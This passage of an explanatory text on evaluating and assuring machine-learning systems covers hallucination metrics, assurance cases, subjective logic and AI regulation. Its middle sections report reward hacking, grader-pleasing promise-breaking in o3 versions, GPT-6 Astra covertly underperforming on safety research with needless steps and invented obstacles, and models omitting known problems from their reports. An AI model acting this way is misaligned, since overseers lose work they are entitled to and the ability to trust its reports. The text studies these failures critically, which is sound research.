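Models can now do far longer tasks, but the same calculation applies to them. A model that "can do" hour-long tasks in this sense completes about half of them, though readers may assume it nearly always succeeds. The last two rows are much less certain than the others because they rely on the shape of the curve, and because even a few faulty tasks would hide a 99 percent success rate.

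Long runs can also produce failures that shorter tests miss. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the limited internal use of a model trained for long-running tasks. The model failed in ways that the company's pre-deployment tests had not captured, partly because its persistence gave it more chances to take unwanted actions. Those tests had sampled from the wrong operational profile. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, and added monitoring of whole runs before restoring limited use.

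### Guessing and declining

A language model that doesn't know a fact can decline to answer, which is a form of selective prediction. Scoring by accuracy alone gives it no reason to decline, because a guess might be right and "I don't know" never counts as correct. The AA-Omniscience test, which Artificial Analysis introduced in 2025, therefore uses two further measures, including an index. According to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, the index adds a point for a right answer, subtracts one for a wrong answer and gives nothing for declining, on a scale from −100 to 100.

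If a correct answer gains one point, a wrong answer loses one, and not answering scores zero, an answer with estimated probability p of being correct gains p − (1 − p) points on average. A model should therefore answer when p is above 50 percent. Uses that require more confidence need a larger penalty. If a wrong answer loses c points, answering raises the expected score only when p exceeds c / (1 + c), so a 95 percent threshold requires a penalty of 19 points.

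The other measure is the "hallucination rate":

hallucination rate = wrong answers / questions not answered correctly.

The denominator of the hallucination rate leaves out every question that the model got right, so a rate of 59 percent doesn't mean that 59 percent of its answers are false. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 tops benchmarks but still hallucinates frequently* gives GPT-5.5 an accuracy of 57 percent and a hallucination rate of 86 percent. The model therefore gave wrong answers to 86 percent of the remaining 43 percent of questions, which is 37 percent of the total. It answered about 94 percent of all questions, and about 39 percent of those answers were wrong.

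The rates for newer models vary widely. Artificial Analysis published the first three figures in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) and the last in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026).

| Model | Wrong answers as a share of questions not answered correctly |
|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high effort | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum effort | 50% |
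| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum effort | 59% |

In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a fall from 92 to 51 percent with GPT-6 Astra. It has since moved to a new version of the test with 3,000 questions instead of 6,000, so the 51 and 59 percent figures may not be comparable.

Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) gives that model the highest index score, 54. If this score and the 11 percent come from the same run, the model got about 59 percent of the questions right and 5 percent wrong, and did not fully answer the other 37 percent. About 7 percent of its definite answers would then be wrong. That is a much better basis for trust than GPT-5.5's 39 percent, although the two models took different versions of the test. Whether it is sufficient depends on whether the user can get the remaining questions answered elsewhere.

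A low hallucination rate alone proves little, because a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. The firm's overall Intelligence Index therefore includes accuracy separately, with twice the weight.

### Training against a check

Any check that a computer can run can also be used to train a model. Training against automatically checkable results is now the dominant way to improve a language model after its initial training, according to *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*. This training improves outputs where the check is right, but it also rewards wrong outputs that the check accepts.

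Suppose that on a hard programming task a model writes correct code once in 1,000 attempts, and code that passes the unit tests by cheating once in 100. Training reinforces every attempt that passes, so about ten of every eleven reinforced attempts are cheats. The model's score will rise quickly, while the tests become a much worse guide to whether its code works. Sound verifiers don't deteriorate in this way, because the limit s applies to every possible prover, including one trained to deceive, a guarantee that unit tests, rubrics and model judges lack.

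Training can also teach a model to aim at the grader's verdict in general. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, call this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect, because a model that wants to please its grader and one that does what its developers intend behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. Højmark and colleagues separated the two as follows:

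1. They took saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training.
2. They trained one copy of each version on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The documents for the other copy reversed these preferences.
3. They gave both copies a task in which the model had promised something to a supervisor and could finish only by breaking the promise.
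4. They compared how often the two copies broke it.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version mostly kept its promise when it had learned that honesty would earn reward, and mostly broke it otherwise. The effect also appeared in harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Across 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader, while their choices between other parties, such as users and developers, changed comparatively little. Højmark and colleagues also tested a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that others had trained to cheat on tests. It shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

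These versions of o3 are not the model that OpenAI released, and the documents described an unusually sharp conflict between grader and developer. The measurement can also fail. In some transcripts, models identified the conflict as a test and sided with the user because they predicted that graders would reward that.

A reward-seeking model can score highly on every check it believes a grader will read, but that score is poor evidence about its work when it believes nobody is checking. Test inputs all fall in the first case, so test scores may not reflect the model's work on many of the inputs it receives in use.

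### Work that falls short without notice

Most of the checks described so far test for wrong outputs. An agent can also do less than it could and report an obstacle that doesn't exist. *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (OpenAI, November 2026) describes this behavior. OpenAI researchers had noticed that when they used GPT-6 Astra for safety research, it abandoned working solutions, added unnecessary preliminary steps and reported invented problems. One project stalled for days until the researcher switched to another model.

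According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, OpenAI built pairs of coding tasks to measure how a task's description affects how much of it a model completes. The code in each pair was technically identical, but the names, comments and documentation presented it either as safety research or as research on making models more capable. OpenAI then used a hidden rubric to count the completed items. GPT-6 Astra completed about 16 percent of them under the capability description and about 10 percent under the safety description, which is almost 40 percent fewer. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap.

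OpenAI then removed some runs to see what accounted for the difference.

| Runs removed | Remaining gap |
|---|---|
| None | 6 points |
| Open refusals | 5 points |
| Also those whose written reasoning showed a decision to withhold help | 4.7 points |
| Also those whose written reasoning showed any ethical doubt | 0.75 points |

A monitor that looked for refusals or stated intentions would therefore have missed most of the shortfall. The last row links the shortfall to ethical doubt but doesn't prove that doubt caused it, since the tasks that raise doubts may differ in other ways. In another test, an instruction to be careful made the gap 50 percent larger.

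Training seems to have contributed to the gap, which grew from almost nothing to 6 points during reinforcement learning. In one test, a grader used in that training scored covertly falling short higher than openly refusing or doing the whole task, but OpenAI could not establish that this grader caused the gap. Subtracting the changes that one training dataset had made to the model removed the gap, but other experiments indicated that the dataset alone did not explain it.

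People disagree about how alarming this is. In *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, thezvi considers silent sabotage of safety research perhaps the most fundamentally misaligned thing a model could do. An OpenAI employee known as roon replied that the model was merely uncomfortable with tasks such as training other models to get around safeguards. OpenAI found no evidence of a strategy to obstruct safety research, though it could not rule out motives that the written reasoning didn't reveal. The researcher Neel Nanda objected that an aligned model would tell the user it didn't want to help.

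Nanda's objection holds whatever the motive was. A researcher can use another model after an open refusal, but a false report of a technical obstacle may lead the researcher to conclude that a workable method is impossible, and that wrong conclusion may end up in a safety assessment.

OpenAI's comparison is a metamorphic test applied to averages, because changing only the description should not change how much work the model does. The test can detect a shortfall across many tasks but not in a single output. Even under the more favourable description, the model left 84 percent of the items undone, so an unfinished task looked like an ordinary failure.

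An agent's own account of its work is also unreliable evidence. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, which thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, found both models more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when they reported on their work. Whoever accepts that work has to inspect the files and rerun the tests, because the agent may have left problems out of its summary.

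## Combining the evidence into a decision to accept a system

Before the braking aid enters service, someone must decide whether to accept it. The developers can offer labelled images, a proof about part of the network, 14,978 approaches without a miss and a plan for monitoring. These pieces depend on one another. The count of misses is only as reliable as the labels, and the test result applies to a new airport only if conditions there resemble those in the test. An assurance case sets out these dependencies in a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is acceptable for a stated use. Engineers call it a safety case if it covers only safety.

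The argument for accepting a system is often drawn as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation. The top box holds a claim, such as "the detector meets its safety requirements in the stated conditions". Narrower claims support it, and each branch ends in evidence, such as a test report. Boxes at the side record the context and assumptions.

### Following one requirement through AMLAS

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is a method from the University of York for building such a case while the component is being developed. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out its six stages, each with a pattern of argument for developers to fill in. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the stages with a stop-sign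 detector for a self-driving car, using example figures rather than measured ones.

| Stage | What happens to the requirement | What needs its own justification |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | The hazard is that the car misses a stop sign and collides. The detector must find the sign in 95 percent of frames within 80 metres. | That 95 percent of frames is enough for the car to stop |
| 2. Requirements | The network's mean average precision must be at least 0.90, including in rain, fog and glare. | That 0.90 delivers the 95 percent |
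| 3. Data | Developers collect separate images for training, internal tests and final verification. | That the images match the roads and the camera |
| 4. Learning | They train many networks and choose one that passes the internal tests. | That the type of model and the training suit the task |
| 5. Verification | A separate check finds that mean average precision drops below 0.90 once simulated fog exceeds a level of 0.5. | That fog on the road stays below that level |
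| 6. Deployment | Developers compress the network for the car's computer, repeat the tests and monitor the assumptions. | That the compressed network still meets the requirement |

The step from stage 1 to stage 2 is weak. Average precision is the detector's precision averaged over all levels of recall, and a detection counts only if its box overlaps the labelled box closely enough. A network that finds 91 percent of the signs without a false alarm and never finds the rest scores 0.91. It passes stage 2 but misses the sign in 9 percent of frames, although stage 1 allows misses in only 5 percent.

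Paterson and colleagues also require the detector to place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position. They propose to justify the figure of 0.90 by showing that box errors large enough to violate the precision requirement also violate this limit. The developers need to show the converse, that any detector that violates the position limit also fails the precision requirement. Otherwise, a detector could pass stage 2 and still misplace signs by more than 1.2 metres.

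The developers have to justify their data in several ways. The example lists six features of the surroundings, such as rain and damage to the sign, with three or four levels each. That makes 1,728 combinations, and the developers need images of every one that can really occur. The car will drive in Britain, but their images were taken in Germany with a different camera. They remove the irrelevant signs, argue that the cameras are comparable and add synthetic images to make up for having too few of heavy rain. One piece of evidence doesn't match its claim. Each box must contain the whole stop sign even if something hides part of it, but the evidence is that the labellers learned to label partly hidden vehicles.

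Stage 5 requires working out what a fog level of 0.5 corresponds to on a real road. Paterson and colleagues also want the detector to spot signs in fog at least as well as a highly competent driver, which requires measuring drivers on the same scale.

An assurance claim point marks a link of this kind in the diagram and attaches a separate argument for trusting it. That argument can concern the context (the description of British roads is right), the evidence (the fog test is sound) or the inference (0.90 delivers 95 percent). AMLAS places two assurance claim points where the claim about the network refers to the model and its data. The verification results must show that the network meets its requirements, and the arguments about data and training give reasons to believe those results.

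### Sufficiency of the outputs and sufficiency of evidence

The 95 percent in stage 1 concerns the sufficiency of the outputs, which is separate from whether the test evidence is sufficient to justify claiming 95 percent. Suppose a detector finds the sign in 48 of 50 independent frames, or 96 percent. By the exact binomial limit, its true rate could be as low as 88 percent at 95 percent confidence, so its outputs may be sufficient, but the evidence is too weak to show it. If it found the sign in 4,800 of 5,000 frames, the lower limit would be above 95 percent, and the evidence would support the claim. If it found the sign in only 4,500 of 5,000, there would be strong evidence that its outputs are insufficient.

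An assurance case that gives only the 96 percent does not show this difference. Herd and Burton (2024), in *Can you trust your ML metrics?*, found in experiments that single figures for common measures tend to overestimate a model's performance. They recommend reporting probable bounds instead.

### Uncertainty that more data can't remove

Sampling error is only one source of doubt about an assurance case. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (Burton and Herd, 2023) sorts these doubts using a four-level scale from the economist Sheila Dow. The examples in the table apply the scale to the stop-sign detector.

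| Level | What is uncertain | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chance events in the world | Whether fog will surround the next sign |
| 2 | How precisely the evidence measures a probability | The confidence interval for the miss rate |
| 3 | Whether the evidence is complete and relevant | Whether the test images include the kinds of fog on the route |
| 4 | Whether people understand how the problem is structured | Whether anyone knows all the conditions that can hide a sign |

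More test images narrow the interval at level 2, but images from the same source can leave levels 3 and 4 unchanged. Burton and Herd call the difference between the estimated failure rate and the rate in operation the assurance gap. Statistics alone can't close this gap, because every estimate depends on assumptions about which inputs will occur.

One paper applies the scale to a pedestrian detector and finds that the grounding problem leaves severe uncertainty at level 4. The developers could avoid much of this uncertainty by requiring the system to detect every obstacle, human or not. A detector of unfamiliar inputs raises doubts about all three kinds of link. Its developers have to define "unfamiliar", measure how well the detector works on rare events, and show that unfamiliar inputs cause a significant share of failures.

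Burton and Herd conclude that developers can still make a convincing case if they acknowledge these doubts and restrict the conditions of use to compensate.

### Calculating confidence with subjective logic

Several researchers have tried to calculate how much confidence an assurance case deserves. Subjective logic represents confidence in a claim by three numbers that add up to 1: belief b, disbelief d and uncertainty u. With r observations in favour and s against,

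b = r / (r + s + W), d = s / (r + s + W), u = W / (r + s + W),

where W is usually 2. With no observations, the uncertainty is 1. Eighteen in favour and none against give a belief of 0.9 and an uncertainty of 0.1.

*Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (Herd, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) assigns such numbers to every claim and to every step between claims. In its example, a system is safe if it controls two hazards. One piece of evidence supports the claim about the first hazard, and either of two protections is enough to control the second.

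| Item | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence on hazard 1 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Evidence on protection A against hazard 2 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Evidence on protection B against hazard 2 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Claim: hazard 1 is under control | 0.82 | 0 | 0.18 |
| Claim: hazard 2 is under control | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Claim: the system is safe | 0.74 | 0.05 | 0.21 |

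Hazard 2 has the higher belief despite its weaker evidence, because either protection is enough on its own. Each step in the argument also reduces confidence. Herd and colleagues give each step a belief of 0.95, so even with perfect evidence, belief in the top claim falls to 0.86 (0.95³) after three steps. At the same rate, it would fall to 0.60 after ten.

*Safe AI* (2022) warns that methods of this kind can give implausible results. Suppose the claim that the braking aid is safe means that it fails in fewer than 2 approaches in 10,000, but it misses 10 signs in 1,000 approaches, which is 50 times the limit. If the developers count each success as an observation in favour of the claim, the formula still gives a belief of 0.99, because the count measures how often the aid succeeds rather than whether its failure rate is below the limit. Burton, Herd and Zacchi (2024) address this problem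 with a method for judging whether a measured quantity meets a safety requirement.

The calculation also assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent. Herd and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption often fails, for example when several measures come from one dataset. Someone has to choose the 0.95 for each step, usually by judgement. The method is most useful for finding which link lowers the result most. A top-level belief of 0.74 is a poor basis for accepting a system, because nobody has shown that systems with that score are safe about three quarters of the time.

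### When the component chooses actions

AMLAS assumes that people can label the correct output for each input. That assumption fails in reinforcement learning, where a component learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. For example, a vehicle crossing a yard can take many acceptable routes, and whether a left turn was correct depends on what the vehicle does next.

*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts the method as AMLAS-RL. The six stages remain, but in stage 3 the developers write plans for training, internal testing and verification instead of collecting three labelled datasets. The data requirements now apply mainly to the simulator, which must reproduce the real physics and cover the conditions of use. Testers judge whole sequences of actions, and the failure log also records sequences. The SCSC,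 a British club of safety engineers, made a similar change to its assurance objectives, replacing a reference to "training, test and verification data" because it implied labelled examples.

The example is a simulated delivery vehicle with limited energy. It must reach its goal in at least 60 percent of missions, spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones and collide with an obstacle in at most 10 percent of missions. Training rewards it for getting closer to the goal and penalizes it slightly for each step in an unsafe zone and heavily for a collision. The developers ran 1,000 random trials. A separate verification team ran 500 more, plus 250 that started close to the obstacle.

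| Measure | Internal test | Verification, random starts | Verification, starts near the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missions that reach the goal | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% |
| Average time steps in unsafe zones | 15.9 | 15.5 | 23.5 |
| Missions that end in a collision | 7.6% | 5.4% | 7.6% |

Imrie and colleagues conclude that the vehicle meets its requirements in general but not when it starts near the obstacle, and that the developers should return to stage 3. The evidence for the general claim is weaker than their conclusion implies. With 602 successes in 1,000 trials, the 95 percent interval for the true success rate is about 57 to 63 percent, so the test doesn't establish that the rate is at least 60 percent. The drop to 57.6 percent could also be due to chance. The limit on unsafe zones applies to each mission, and an average of 15.9 steps can't show that the vehicle respects it, because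 a quarter of missions could have spent 60 steps there and the rest almost none.

The verification team also built a simplified mathematical model of the vehicle and checked formulas against it. The paper defines code 2 as a collision and code 3 as reaching the goal, but its formulas swap them. As written, they require the vehicle to collide in at least 60 percent of missions. The reported results, 60.4 percent arrivals and 5.8 percent collisions, suggest that the mistake is only in the text. AMLAS calls for a written justification that each formula expresses the requirement behind it, and a reviewer checking that justification should catch such a mistake.

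A high reward isn't evidence of safety either, because the vehicle may earn it in an undesirable way. Imrie and colleagues give the example of a vehicle that learns to always drive in reverse, which could be dangerous depending on how it carries the goods.

### Cases built from favourable evidence

Critics of assurance cases object that a developer starts from the claim that the system is safe and then collects whatever evidence supports it. Each pattern in AMLAS does begin with a claim of success and has places for supporting evidence, and a developer with a deadline has little reason to look for evidence against the claim.

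Developers can include evidence against a safety case's claims in the case itself. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* has templates for "argument defeaters", which are reasons why a claim might be false. Developers have to answer each one or show that it is unresolved. Counter-evidence can also come from operating the system. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) attaches measurable indicators to claims and counts each violation of an indicator as disbelief in the claim. Some problems appear only in use. The safety case for an AI system that helps diagnose prostate cancer needed a new hazard analysis after deployment revealed outputs that correctly reported cancer but marked too little of the tissue.

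Independent review is another safeguard. Hawkins and colleagues require the verification data to stay hidden from the developers, and want those collecting it to look for realistic ways to make the model fail. For more critical systems, they suggest using a separate team or organisation. In the AMLAS-RL example, the internal test found no problem, but the verification team found a weakness by starting the vehicle near the obstacle.

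These replies work only if reviewers can see what went wrong during development. In the earlier example of 20 versions, a reviewer who saw only the one that passed would trust it too much. AMLAS requires a log of the key decisions in training, so a reviewer can ask how many versions there were. Even an honest developer's case will leave out defeaters that nobody thought of.

### What laws and standards require

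Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy and robustness and to perform consistently throughout their life. Providers must state the level of accuracy, and how they measured it, in the instructions for use. The Act doesn't specify an appropriate level for any system.

These duties don't apply yet. An amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and education, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices and lifts, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). A system already on the market by the relevant date falls under the rules only if its design later changes significantly. The duties were postponed partly because the technical standards were late. Once the EU publishes references to the standards,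 a provider that follows them will be presumed to comply, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026). The new dates hold even if the standards are late again.

Article 15 doesn't apply directly to cars and aircraft, which have their own EU safety laws. Car and aircraft engineers consult documents from the standards bodies ISO, IEC, SAE and EUROCAE, and from EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency.

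| Document | Status | What it covers | Number, process or neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 15, EU AI Act | Law, applying from December 2027 or August 2028 | Appropriate accuracy and robustness, with the accuracy declared to users | Neither |
| ISO/PAS 8800, road vehicles | Published in December 2024 | Safety requirements for AI components, and an assurance argument that they are met | Process |
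| ISO/IEC TR 5469, functional safety in general | Published in January 2024 | Properties, risks and methods, for information only | Neither |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440, its successor | Still a draft in 2025 | Requirements for using AI in safety functions | Process |
| EASA's guidance on machine learning | Second concept paper in 2024, formal proposal in November 2025 | Objectives for data, training and verification, with measures the applicant chooses | Process |
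| ARP6983 / ED-324, by SAE G-34 and EUROCAE WG-114 | Still a draft in 2025 | Development and approval of aircraft products that contain machine learning | Process |

None of them sets a general pass mark for a model's outputs, and one would make little sense because the acceptable error rate depends on the system. ISO/PAS 8800 builds on an earlier standard, ISO 21448, which has developers define their own acceptance criteria, such as an acceptable accident rate. A developer can follow a process carefully and still choose criteria that are too lenient, so the assurance case has to justify that choice as well as the test results.

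Aviation comes closest to setting a fixed number, because it limits how often a failure of each severity may occur. But Pai derived the braking aid's limits on missed signs and missed images from one of these limits, and whoever accepts the aid has to check those derivations.
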